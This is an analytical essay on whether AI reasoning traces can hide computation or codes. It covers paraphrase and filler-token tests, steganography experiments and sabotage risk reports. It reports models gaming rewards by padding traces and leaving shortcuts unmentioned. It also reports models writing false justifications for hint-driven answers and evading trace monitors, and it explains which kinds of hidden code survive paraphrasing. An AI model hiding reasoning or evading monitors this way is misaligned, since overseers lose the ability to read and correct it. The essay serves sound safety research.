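Deleting only the odd passages gives a result just as ambiguous as swapping the whole trace, even though it seems more precise. Suppose in the concert hall problem, the model writes "sub37 285 vantage" instead of "322 − 37 = 285 usable seats". Deleting this line removes the number 285. If the model can't repeat the calculation without writing it down, its answer will be wrong. This would happen whether "vantage" was a meaningless habit or carried a hidden message.

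Deleting strange-looking text can lower performance even when the text has no useful content. Deletion leaves an unfamiliar gap, shortens the trace and may remove readable words that a judge mistakenly marked as gibberish. Researchers can estimate these effects by deleting an equal amount of ordinary text from elsewhere in the trace, or by replacing the odd passage with filler tokens. These controls show whether the passage's content matters, but not whether it is a code or shorthand.

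A plain translation can separate the two. In the example, a translator would write "322 − 37 = 285 usable seats". If the model then answered correctly, the passage's ordinary meaning would have been enough. If "vantage" had also encoded that the price was per seat, the translation would lose that information and accuracy would stay low.

The translator should not see the final answer and must not add missing calculations. Otherwise it may solve the problem and put the solution into the translation, which would make a code look like shorthand. Researchers should also have the translator rewrite ordinary passages of the same length, to measure how much accuracy changes just because another model has rewritten part of the trace.

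If accuracy returns after a faithful translation, the model needed only the readable meaning. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the passage may contain a code or the translator may have misunderstood the shorthand. Using several translators and giving them many examples of how the model uses each word would help. OpenAI's researchers needed this kind of context to understand "scoreboard".

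The closest published result is in Jose's paper, which, according to Schoen, mentions that paraphrasing illegible sections restored performance in some cases. In those cases at least, the useful content could be put into readable language. Given the problems with R1's host, the test is worth repeating on models with a verified setup.

Luo and colleagues gave Astra's reasoning to other models. The stronger ones used it with little apparent loss, while weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer that was already in the text. This is indirect evidence for shorthand over a private code, because the stronger models had never learned a code from Astra. However, the stronger models could solve some of the problems on their own, so the result would be more convincing for problems they couldn't.

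Whether strange-looking text counts as code or shorthand depends on the reader. A weak monitor may not be able to follow text that a stronger model can translate easily. For monitoring, whether the assigned monitor can read a trace matters more than whether the trace is readable in principle.

Mythos 5's card puzzle would be a good place to try the translation test. Because the text became incomprehensible only gradually, a translator could learn the model's abbreviations from the early part and follow them as they changed. Anthropic could then find where translations stop preserving the model's accuracy.

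## What the tests show when the truth is known

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far without knowing whether the traces contained hidden content, so they could not check their results. A null result, in which rewriting or cutting a trace makes no measurable difference, is evidence against hidden content only if the same test would have detected it. Cases where the truth is known help researchers judge whether it would have. In some of these cases, the text before the answer has no content but still helps the model. In others, researchers gave a model a reason to hide something in its trace, or planted hidden information themselves.

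### Why dots can help

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can use filler tokens. This had been unclear, and the language models of 2023 gained nothing from them. The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must classify whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both positions, and 10 ends in 0.

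On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the model was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately. With a row of dots before the answer, it was right every time.

The puzzle suits dots because it splits into pieces that can be computed independently. A list of 12 strings contains 66 pairs. Each dot can add up one pair, and the next layer can check whether the list contains a third string that brings the sum to zero. The position that gives the answer then only has to check whether any dot found one.

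Serial problems such as repeated squaring don't split up like this, and dots add no layers for working through them. Pfau and colleagues explain formally that a transformer using dots can solve only problems in TC⁰, as long as the number of dots grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. Dots seem to let the model solve more problems within TC⁰, but unlike a long written trace, they can't take it beyond the class.

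The model had difficulty learning to use the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, its accuracy stayed around 71% on lists of 14, no better than without dots. It learned the skill when half of the examples included the sums of all the pairs, which showed it a parallel method. It failed to learn the skill in eight of nine runs from examples with step-by-step reasoning, in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Most reasoning in human writing is step-by-step, so there was little reason in 2024 to expect large language models to pick up the skill from ordinary text.

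### Filler tokens and repeated problems in recent models

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the 2023 hidden-reasoning paper with Roger, found that some recent models perform better with filler tokens, even without special training. According to Brauer and colleagues, these models included Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The largest gain they cite is for Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy on questions that chain three facts together rose from 18% to 34% when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300. Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem several times can help in the same way.

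Filler can help a model chain facts, which is a serial task, even though it adds only parallel computation. A large model has enough layers for a few steps in a row, and filler seems to make it more reliable at those steps. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations that took four calculations in a row. It solved 31% of them without filler and 61% with it. On sums of two facts, such as two atomic numbers, the internal states at the filler dots contained both facts even when the answer was wrong, though in those cases they lacked the sum.

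Models can also produce the filler themselves. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason, not to reason in words, and showed it examples with filler. It wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots and to 46% when it counted to 25.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, without filler and with a count from 1 to 100 as filler.

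| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
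| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

All three Claude models gained on both tasks. None of the seven open-weight models gained clearly on arithmetic, but several did on multiplication.

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is probably unreliable. Anthropic does not let users write the start of that model's reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have distorted its results. The margins of error also suggest that the 91.7% is based on less than a tenth as many replies as the matching figure for Opus 4.5. If the replies that counted were mostly on easier problems, the gain would look larger than it was.

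Higher accuracy with filler doesn't always mean that the model worked on the problem at the filler positions. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from those positions to everything before them, including the question. The filler still improved the model's multiplication, so it must have helped in some other way, for example by changing how the model distributed its attention. The evidence of hidden computation is stronger for the models that Brauer and colleagues studied, because copying the internal states at the filler dots from one question to another also transferred the answer.

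### How far Claude gets without a trace

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) expresses this ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of problem that the model solves half the time. Greenblatt had estimated the length of each math problem as the time people need to solve it. Without a trace, the horizon was about 2.4 minutes for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. It rose to about 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem five times.

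The repeats therefore extended the horizon by a little over a third, and the newer model had no visible advantage over the older one. These are short problems, and Anthropic judges that Opus 4.6 is probably too weak without visible reasoning to repeatedly work out a complex sabotage plan without anyone noticing. The inference is reasonable, but a horizon for math problems is only indirect evidence about planning.

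Anthropic took care to use problems the model had not seen. On AIME 2025, where most problems take experienced people at least ten minutes, Opus 4.6 scored highly even without a reasoning trace. Anthropic attributes this to leaked benchmark material rather than strong hidden reasoning.

The leak may also have affected the paraphrase test on Opus 4.6, which used AIME 2025. If the leaked material was already in the pretraining data, both copies of the base model could have memorized some of the answers. Their scores would then have depended less on their reasoning, making the loss of a code harder to detect. Leakage may also be why Anthropic switched to an internal benchmark in the next test.

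### Why paraphrasing cannot detect this computation

Paraphrasing shouldn't affect computation that doesn't depend on the words. Brauer and colleagues in effect tested this on a known case by comparing different kinds of filler. On sums of one fact and one given number, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%, and dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Someone who "paraphrased" the dots into letters would have found no loss of accuracy and might have concluded that nothing was hidden.

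Roger's design has the same limitation, because both copies of the base model wrote their own traces during the test and so had plenty of positions to compute at. The length filter made the number of positions even more similar between the two kinds of trace. Roger's separate baseline of counting to 3,000 is better evidence about this kind of computation.

Filler can also cause the opposite mistake, in which a fall in accuracy suggests a code that isn't there. With Fibonacci numbers as filler, Qwen3.5-397B did 1.5 points better at multiplication. With the names of animals, fruits or colors, its accuracy dropped to almost zero, and it often wrote long replies instead of short answers. Someone who saw that drop after replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names might suspect that the numbers contained a code. But Baherwani and colleagues used the same filler for every problem, so it could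 not have carried information about any of them.

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 can probably do some reasoning during extended thinking that is unrelated to what it writes, and that the paraphrase test would miss it. It argues that this reasoning must be almost strictly parallel and therefore much weaker than the kind the test is designed to detect.

This argument holds for an ordinary transformer, where long serial work has to pass through the text, provided that the paraphraser destroys any codes. But a real trace, unlike a row of dots, contains readable intermediate results, and the model could use each one as a new starting point for hidden parallel work. Experiments with pure filler may therefore understate how much hidden work a model can do alongside a normal trace, at least on the trace's topic.

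Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether such computation could serve a second goal. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" if the product had a certain property. When the rule was to answer "N/A" for odd products, the model followed it in 33.5% of the cases where it applied without filler and 44.5% with filler. Its multiplication didn't get worse. For two harder properties, it followed the rule in at most 10% of cases, and filler made no significant difference.

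This shows that filler can help a model do a task without leaving any sign of it in the text before the answer. But the help was limited. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model needed to check only the last digit of each number, and it still missed more than half of the cases.

### A model with a reason to hide its work

All of this computation bypasses the words. Baherwani and colleagues instead tested whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to hide information in readable text. They gave Qwen3-235B two school math problems in one prompt. The model wrote a trace for each, and the main part of its reward depended on solving the second problem.

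In one version, GPT-4o monitored the first trace and lowered the reward if the trace contained work on the second problem. In another, the reward fell when the second trace took up a larger share of the text, which gave the model a reason to move work on the second problem into the first trace. Baherwani and colleagues then removed the first trace or replaced it with random tokens. If the model had hidden useful work there, it should have solved fewer of the second problems in both cases.

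In the monitored version, the model wrote a first trace with almost no content and solved 96.5% of the second problems. Removing that trace lowered the score to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token brought the score all the way back. The model needed something in that position, regardless of what it was, so deletion alone would have wrongly suggested that the trace held a small amount of hidden information.

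In the version that penalized a long second trace, the model raised its reward by padding the first trace with lengthy reasoning about the first problem, which made the second trace a smaller share of the total. Removing the first trace did not reduce accuracy on the second problem, but removing the second trace did. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the model gamed the reward in every version of the two-problem test and never encoded anything about the second problem in the first trace.

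This result offers little reassurance. In the monitored version, the model could solve the second problem openly in its second trace, so it had no reason to hide work in the first. In the other version, padding was far easier than inventing a code. The experiment shows that a model will use an easy workaround when the reward allows it, but not what the model would have learned if the researchers had also blocked padding.

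It is also unclear whether the removal test would detect a real code, because none appeared. If the first trace had contained real information, removing it would probably have caused a drop in accuracy that random tokens could not reverse. But the school problems were easy for this model. If it could solve most of them with little written work, even a working code would have added few correct answers.

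The researchers did find a weaker signal in a separate experiment with one problem at a time. The trained model came to use words such as "wait" and "however" as a cue for which part of its own trace to rely on, while another model that read the same trace was misled. The cue conveyed very little and depended on an answer stated openly in the text. But these words are common in ordinary traces, so a reader would have no reason to suspect them, and a paraphraser that preserved the meaning would probably keep the change of direction they mark.

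Other experiments suggest that the lack of a code in the two-problem test was due more to the incentives than to a basic inability. McCarthy, Skaf and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, showed that models can learn substitute wording when training penalizes the usual wording. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, surveyed 28 models without such training and found them mostly poor at hidden reasoning.

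### How many hidden bits survive a paraphrase

Researchers can avoid waiting for a model to develop a code by planting hidden information themselves. Roger and Greenblatt did this in 2023, in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. Their measure has three steps:

1. An encoder answers a user's question and hides a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer and tries to keep its useful meaning.
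3. A decoder tries to recover the bits from the rewritten text.

The result is the average number of bits that get through. Roger and Greenblatt also graded answer quality before and after paraphrasing, because training would eliminate a scheme that ruins the answer, and a paraphraser that ruins it would be useless as a defense.

GPT-3.5 paraphrased answers to general instructions and to algebra problems. In the plain version, it received only the answer. In the context-aware version, it also received the question and kept only what was relevant to that question. On the algebra problems, both versions removed a large part of the hidden information, and the context-aware version removed nearly all of it. Only two of the six schemes still conveyed a noticeable amount, in answers of about 750 characters.

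This is the most direct evidence that paraphrasing can destroy a code, but it is hard to apply to Anthropic's later tests. The best results in 2023 came from a paraphraser that could drop irrelevant material. The paraphraser in the later tests apparently had to keep every step, so a code hidden in irrelevant material would have had a better chance of surviving.

The 2023 measure could overstate or understate how much real models can hide. People spent a long time designing the schemes and let the encoder and decoder agree on secrets in advance. Some schemes also needed more serial steps than a model could carry out within a forward pass. A model that stumbled on a code during training would have none of these advantages. But a much more capable model might find patterns in language that people would not think of, and a weaker paraphraser might not understand the text well enough to remove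 them.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest that a model could hide information in its choice of illustration for an abstract idea. A weak paraphraser may be unable to come up with a different illustration that works as well. Zhou and May later confirmed that schemes of this kind, which put the information into the meaning of the text, can survive paraphrasing.

Counting bits also measures something different from accuracy. A few surviving bits are harmless if the model needs hundreds to solve a problem, but Roger and Greenblatt point out that a single bit might be enough for several AI systems to coordinate a sudden action. Paraphrasing also measurably lowered the quality of honest answers with nothing hidden in them, so a small loss of accuracy after paraphrasing is normal.

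### How well models control their traces

Another way to judge a null result is to ask whether the model could deliberately hide content. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) addresses this indirectly, with the kind of test Anthropic later ran on Opus 4.8. The test has more than 13,000 tasks that set rules for the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence.

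The 13 models that OpenAI tested followed the rules in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They did much better when the rules applied to their final answers. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), gives the example of reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this only 5% of the time. The models usually understood the task, since they often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the rule, but they kept breaking it.

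Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. One small open model, OLMo-3-7B, lost more than 90% of its control during math training. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised the scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that models at that time probably could not disguise their reasoning well enough to threaten monitoring, but warned that this could change.

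In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI also reported that Astra's traces are harder to monitor. According to the news site Forkast, control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The March results had suggested that more reinforcement learning would reduce control. Either that trend does not hold for the largest models, or something else about Astra outweighed it.

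The low scores from March may also understate how much control the models have. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that low scores partly reflect models' habit of beginning their traces with stock phrases. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 followed such rules much more often when the prompts were better.

Following a rule about lowercase letters is much simpler than hiding a calculation. OpenAI calls its tasks a stand-in for the test it would ideally run, which would use models that have bad goals of their own and try to evade a monitor. A model that can avoid a word on request might be able to keep a topic out of its trace, but to use a code it would also have to store information in the text and read it back later.

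A low score is also weak evidence against codes that arise unintentionally. The meanings of o3's odd words shifted during reinforcement learning, although nobody told it to change its vocabulary. A model could fail to follow nearly every instruction about its trace and still have learned to use words that no longer mean what a reader assumes.

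## How much a null result can rule out

If a model scores about as well after its reasoning is paraphrased, that limits how much a hidden code can contribute to its accuracy. In the discussion of Anthropic's post on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reader asked how Roger could tell whether the model used no code or the paraphraser had failed to disrupt one. Roger agreed this was a concern and answered with a rough calculation.

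### Roger's bound

Let G be the gap in accuracy between the copy trained on original traces and the copy trained on paraphrases. Let H be the accuracy the model would lose if its code disappeared completely, and f the share of the code that the paraphraser destroys. If destroying a share f of the code costs at least a share f of its benefit, then G ≥ f × H, and therefore

H ≤ G / f

Roger looked at the paraphrases and saw that they standardized the style and varied the wording at random. He would have been very surprised if they broke less than 20% of the link between form and content. If f is 20%, the hidden contribution is at most five times the gap, or about 7 points. Writing a trace raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so by this estimate a hidden code accounts for at most about a seventh of the benefit.

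Roger also said he would be worried if a future model showed a gap of 5 points. By the same calculation, hidden content could then contribute as much as 25 points, about half of the benefit of reasoning.

The 20% is a judgment based on reading examples, and the bound is sensitive to it. The table shows the maximum hidden contribution, in percentage points, for the 1.4-point gap Roger found and for a true gap of 3.5 points, which could have been measured as 1.4 by chance.

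| Share of the code destroyed | Gap of 1.4 points | Gap of 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 7 |
| 20% | 7 | 17.5 |
| 10% | 14 | 35 |
| 5% | 28 | 70 |

If the true gap is 1.4 points, a code could account for all 50 points only if the paraphraser destroyed less than 3% of it. That is hard to believe for a code in the wording, since the paraphraser reworded most sentences.

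But f depends on the code. Roger's paraphraser would destroy most of a code based on pronouns but none of a code based on the number of checks. If a code survives completely, f is zero and the bound sets no limit. Most of the codes that Anwar and colleagues planted came close to surviving completely.

### Sampling error

Chance also affects the gap. If each copy solves 90% of the problems and gives 1,500 independent answers, the standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,500), or 0.77 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large, about 1.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 2.1 points.

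Dividing this margin by f = 20% gives almost 11 points. The true gap could be as large as 1.4 + 2.1 = 3.5 points, which would raise the bound from 7 points to 17.5, about a third of the benefit of reasoning. With Roger's own figure for the standard error, about one point per score, the bound is roughly 21 points.

These margins are probably too wide. As Roger pointed out, both copies attempted the same problems, and a problem that is hard for both lowers both scores without changing the gap. Only problems that one copy solves and the other fails add uncertainty. The copies would disagree on 18% of the problems if their results were independent, but if they disagreed on only 8%, the margin would be 1.4 points.

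The AIME 2025 test is harder to analyze because each copy gave 480 answers to only 30 problems. A model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again, so 16 attempts at one problem contain less information than single attempts at 16 problems. The table compares the two tests, assuming 80% accuracy on AIME.

| Test and assumption | 95% margin on the gap | Margin divided by 20% |
|---|---|---|
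| MATH, 1,500 independent answers per copy | 2.1 | 11 |
| MATH, copies disagree on 8% of problems | 1.4 | 7 |
| AIME 2025, 480 independent answers per copy | 5.1 | 25 |
| AIME 2025, all 16 attempts at a problem turn out alike | 20 | 101 |

The last row is an extreme case, calculated as if each copy gave only 30 independent answers and without adjusting for both copies facing the same problems. The appropriate margin depends on the question. If researchers want to know whether paraphrasing matters on these 30 problems, the repeated attempts help, and the difficulty of each problem largely cancels out. If they want to know whether it matters for competition math in general, they have a sample of only 30 problems, which may not include every kind.

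For example, a model might use a code on only one of the 30 problems and depend on it for every answer to that problem. Even if the paraphraser destroyed the code completely, the gap would be 3.3 points, within the 5.1-point margin. Anthropic's error bars can't be used to judge the gap directly, because they show the uncertainty of each score separately. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the internal benchmark Anthropic used later.

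### When damage and loss are not proportional

Roger's bound assumes that destroying a fifth of a code removes at least a fifth of its benefit. Whether this is true depends on how the code works.

Paraphrasing removes more of the benefit when the hidden code is fragile. Suppose the model needs ten hidden bits to reach the answer, and the paraphraser destroys each with a probability of 20%. All ten survive in 11% of traces (0.8¹⁰), so paraphrasing removes 89% of the benefit. A gap of 1.4 points would then mean that the hidden content contributes at most 1.6 points, much less than Roger's estimate.

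Paraphrasing removes less of a redundant code. Suppose the model stores each bit three times, in its list style, its pronouns and its sentence openings, and can recover the bit from any one of them. If the paraphraser destroys each copy independently with a probability of 20%, it destroys all three 0.8% of the time. Even a code that adds 50 points to the model's score would then produce a gap of only 0.4 points.

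This kind of redundancy is possible but not very likely. The three copies would have to be in different forms, because a paraphraser that puts all lists into one format removes every bit stored in list styles. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't reward a code for surviving a paraphraser that isn't used in training, though it could reward some redundancy as protection against unlucky sampling. Roger's experiment with deleted words can't rule out a redundant code either, because such a code would also survive the loss of a few words.

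Roger later added to the comment that a small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the 50-point benefit. Suppose the first tenth raises accuracy by 43 points and the rest by only 7. A code worth 7 points could then be equivalent to the last nine tenths of the visible reasoning, although it accounts for only about a seventh of the benefit. This concern is realistic because Zhai and colleagues found in their truncation tests that a short opening was often enough for a correct answer.

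Roger was unsure how much this weakens the argument, because he cares most about whether a model can reason without revealing anything about the topic. That is a reasonable priority, but a math trace states its topic openly, and the experiment measures only whether hidden content helps with the problem under discussion. A model might be able to hide a useful calculation in a trace about the same problem long before it could hide an unrelated plan there.

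A model may also make up for a lost code by writing more. Von Recum and colleagues found that open models mostly kept their accuracy after an intervention, but the length of their traces changed considerably. A copy without a code might reach the same answers by spelling out in words what the code had stored. The copies in Roger's test had room to do this because they learned from traces with a high thinking budget. Comparing the lengths of the two copies' traces, or limiting both to the same short length, would help detect this.

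### Whether the copies could have learned a code

Anwar and colleagues objected that the two scores will also match if neither copy learned the code. Researchers can allow for this if their calculation includes the score of the checkpoint that wrote the traces.

Call the checkpoint's accuracy C, the accuracy of the copy trained on original traces O, and the accuracy of the copy trained on paraphrases P. If the first copy failed to learn part of the code, that part of the benefit should be missing from its score and appear in C − O. The part it did learn is subject to Roger's bound. Together, these give

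H ≤ (C − O) + (O − P) / f

Suppose the checkpoint solves 92% of the problems and the copies solve 90% and 89%. With f = 20%, the hidden contribution is at most 2 + 5 = 7 points. If the copies solved only 70% and 69%, the gap between them would still be 1 point, but the limit would be 22 + 5 = 27 points. Ordinary causes, such as too little training data, would probably explain most of a shortfall that large, but the test could not distinguish them from a code.

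The text of Anthropic's post on Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the copy trained on paraphrases with the copy trained on original traces, but doesn't discuss the checkpoint's accuracy. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that the copy trained on paraphrases scored only slightly below the checkpoint. The Opus 4.5 test is more convincing in this respect than the original experiment on Sonnet, even though it used far fewer problems and a paraphraser that sometimes copied long passages.

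The formula assumes that nothing else raises the copies' scores, but the selection of traces might. Roger used only traces that had led to correct answers, so the copies learned only from the checkpoint's successes. This could improve their readable reasoning enough to hide the effect of a missing code on their scores.

Paraphrasing may also help by itself, as it did in *Shape of Thought*. If the paraphraser's style raised P by b points, the gap between the copies would be too small by b, and the limit would rise by b / f. If b were one point, the limit would rise by 5 points.

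Anthropic could measure most of this by training a checkpoint to hide a useful intermediate result in a planted code, such as its list style, and then running the whole test on that checkpoint's traces. If the first copy matched the checkpoint and the second scored much lower, Anthropic would know that the test can detect at least this code. If both copies scored the same, a null result on an ordinary model would rule out little. The experiment would also replace Roger's guess of 20% with a measurement, though only for codes similar to the planted one.

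### What a gap of zero would still miss

Even with unlimited samples and a perfect paraphraser, the test would miss some kinds of hidden reasoning, most obviously reasoning encoded in the text's meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. Roger wrote that he was more worried about this than about codes in the wording, but guessed that current models had equally little of both. The absence of codes in the wording makes other codes less likely if those in the wording are easier to discover by trial and error, but nobody has shown that they are. The changing meanings of o3's vocabulary suggest that training can alter what words mean without changing the style much.

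A commenter on Roger's post expected hidden content to be messier than a code. The commenter thought that training would exploit whatever freedom the text allows, so some passages would look reasonable to a human reader but take on a slightly new meaning for the model. For example, "let me double-check this" might also signal that the previous result should be distrusted. A copy trained on paraphrases could keep such functions or reinvent them. Roger agreed that it would be messy, but considered these cases much less dangerous than thoughts that are independent of what the trace appears to discuss.

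The test also misses codes that a model rarely uses. Suppose a code decides the answer in 1% of attempts, so that losing it would lower accuracy by one point. If the paraphraser destroys a fifth of it, the gap is 0.2 points. Reducing the 95% margin to 0.2 points would take about 170,000 independent answers from each copy instead of 1,500. The copies would also have trouble learning the code, because only about 90 of the roughly 9,000 traces left after Roger's length filter would contain it.

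A model might also use a code only when it has something to hide, in which case math problems would never trigger it. OpenAI's tests in March 2026 suggest that most models at the time had too little control over their traces to do this on purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been an exception. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, it followed rules about its trace 36.1% of the time, the highest rate in the study, while most models stayed below 10%. OpenAI gave 15.4% as the highest rate, so one of the figures may come from a different version of the results. Either way, following such rules is far easier than using a code.

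The test also misses computation that doesn't depend on the words, which the filler-token experiments suggest is real but shallow.

Finally, a paraphrasing test cannot detect considerations that the model left out of its trace, because a paraphraser can only rewrite what is there. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

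Anyone who judged that model by its traces would have concluded that training had made it more honest, and a paraphrase test would probably not have corrected them. If the model could take the shortcut without reasoning about it at length, it did not need to store the shortcut in its punctuation, and paraphrasing the remaining text would have removed nothing the model needed. The 11.2% figure means that the model left some of its shortcuts out of its traces even without the penalty.

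Google gives the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its trace. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google also says it avoids using the output of its trace monitors as a training signal. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarizes the report as finding that the model's traces are readable by default and that the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive, but that doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks. This fits the view that models can fairly easily leave something out of a trace if they don't need to reason about it much in writing.

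Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces are also readable but incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether traces mention hints that changed the model's answer. According to an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude's traces mentioned such hints only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In a further experiment, researchers rewarded the models for wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

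An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the paraphrase test, yet the finished model mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it mattered. These results are compatible because following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model could do it within a forward pass and then write an ordinary-looking solution. The 25% figure may also understate how faithful the traces are. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence the written steps even when the trace never names it, and for some models, other measures rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful.

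Even a readable trace with no hidden code can mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning traces. OpenAI has not explained the drop in detection or given the number of cases, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

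### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has used the paraphrase results as evidence about models and tasks it did not test in its sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model might cause a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. The first, the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), considers Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic had run the paraphrase test only on the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

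Anthropic concludes from the paraphrase test and two other evaluations that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is unlikely to encode intermediate steps in ways people can't read. It considers Opus 4 unlikely to make extensive use of encoded reasoning because the two models' traces have similar content, Anthropic trained them with similar methods, and Opus 4 does only somewhat better on reasoning benchmarks.

This argument is sensible if codes develop gradually, because a small increase in training would then be unlikely to take a model from no useful code to heavy reliance on one. The word "extensive" also keeps the claim modest. But Roger had tested an early checkpoint, not the released version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the argument has an extra step that Anthropic doesn't mention in this passage. The argument also depends on the two models being close, and Anthropic removed its estimate of the difference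 in computing power from the public version.

The more serious objection is that, as Anthropic acknowledges in the same report, training put some pressure on both models that probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their traces. The models' similar training is therefore worrying about harmful topics, even though it is reassuring about math. If the pressure taught Claude 3.7 Sonnet to leave out or disguise harmful information, Opus 4 probably learned to do so too, and Roger's math problems would not have revealed this in either model.

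In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, which had access to the unredacted report, agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4 was low. Its main disagreement was about what the model could do without writing anything down. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely in practice, partly because of experience with earlier models.

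METR objected to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had not specified how complex a task has to be, and METR did not think the claim covered simple thoughts, such as noticing a test or having a misaligned goal. A model might not need to put a hidden goal into words, especially after training that discourages it from doing so. METR suggested stating the limit as the length of task that a model could complete while hiding its reasoning. That would be more useful than a general claim, and Anthropic's later measurements of how well Opus 4.6 does math without a reasoning trace are a step in this direction.

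METR also asked Anthropic to describe how it had ruled out a dramatic difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. In response, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but did not publish the estimate. METR considered this appropriate because the number was commercially sensitive, but counted it among the few redactions that mattered to its assessment. Readers therefore have to rely on METR for an important premise of the argument.

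Anthropic said its conclusions would need another look if a new model had at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes, or reasoned in a way that moved much more of the work outside readable text. It judged that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The similar scores for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 offer some support for the original inference. But by then Anthropic had stopped rewarding or penalizing the content of traces, so Opus 4.5 differs from Opus 4 in the respect that matters most for harmful topics.

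### From math to other subjects

Anthropic ran the paraphrase test on Opus 4.6 itself, so it no longer needed to argue from an earlier model. It still had to argue that the results on math carry over to the situations that matter for sabotage. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic first concedes that it has little confidence that any leading model reports its reasoning completely and accurately, and that it does not regard reading traces as a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general.

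Anthropic then makes the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 may leave out important information, but can't use that information in long step-by-step reasoning unless it writes it down legibly. Anthropic concludes that if the model does not legibly discuss a topic in its trace, it is probably not doing sophisticated sequential reasoning about it.

The paraphrase test matters to this claim because a code would be a way around the limit. Anthropic gives several reasons for extending the result beyond math. Of the subjects it trained the model on heavily, math should be among those that benefit most from encoded reasoning, so a code should have appeared there if anywhere. Anthropic also does not directly train the model to make its reasoning look a particular way, and it knows of no training tasks that would give the model broad harmful goals and therefore a reason to hide its plans.

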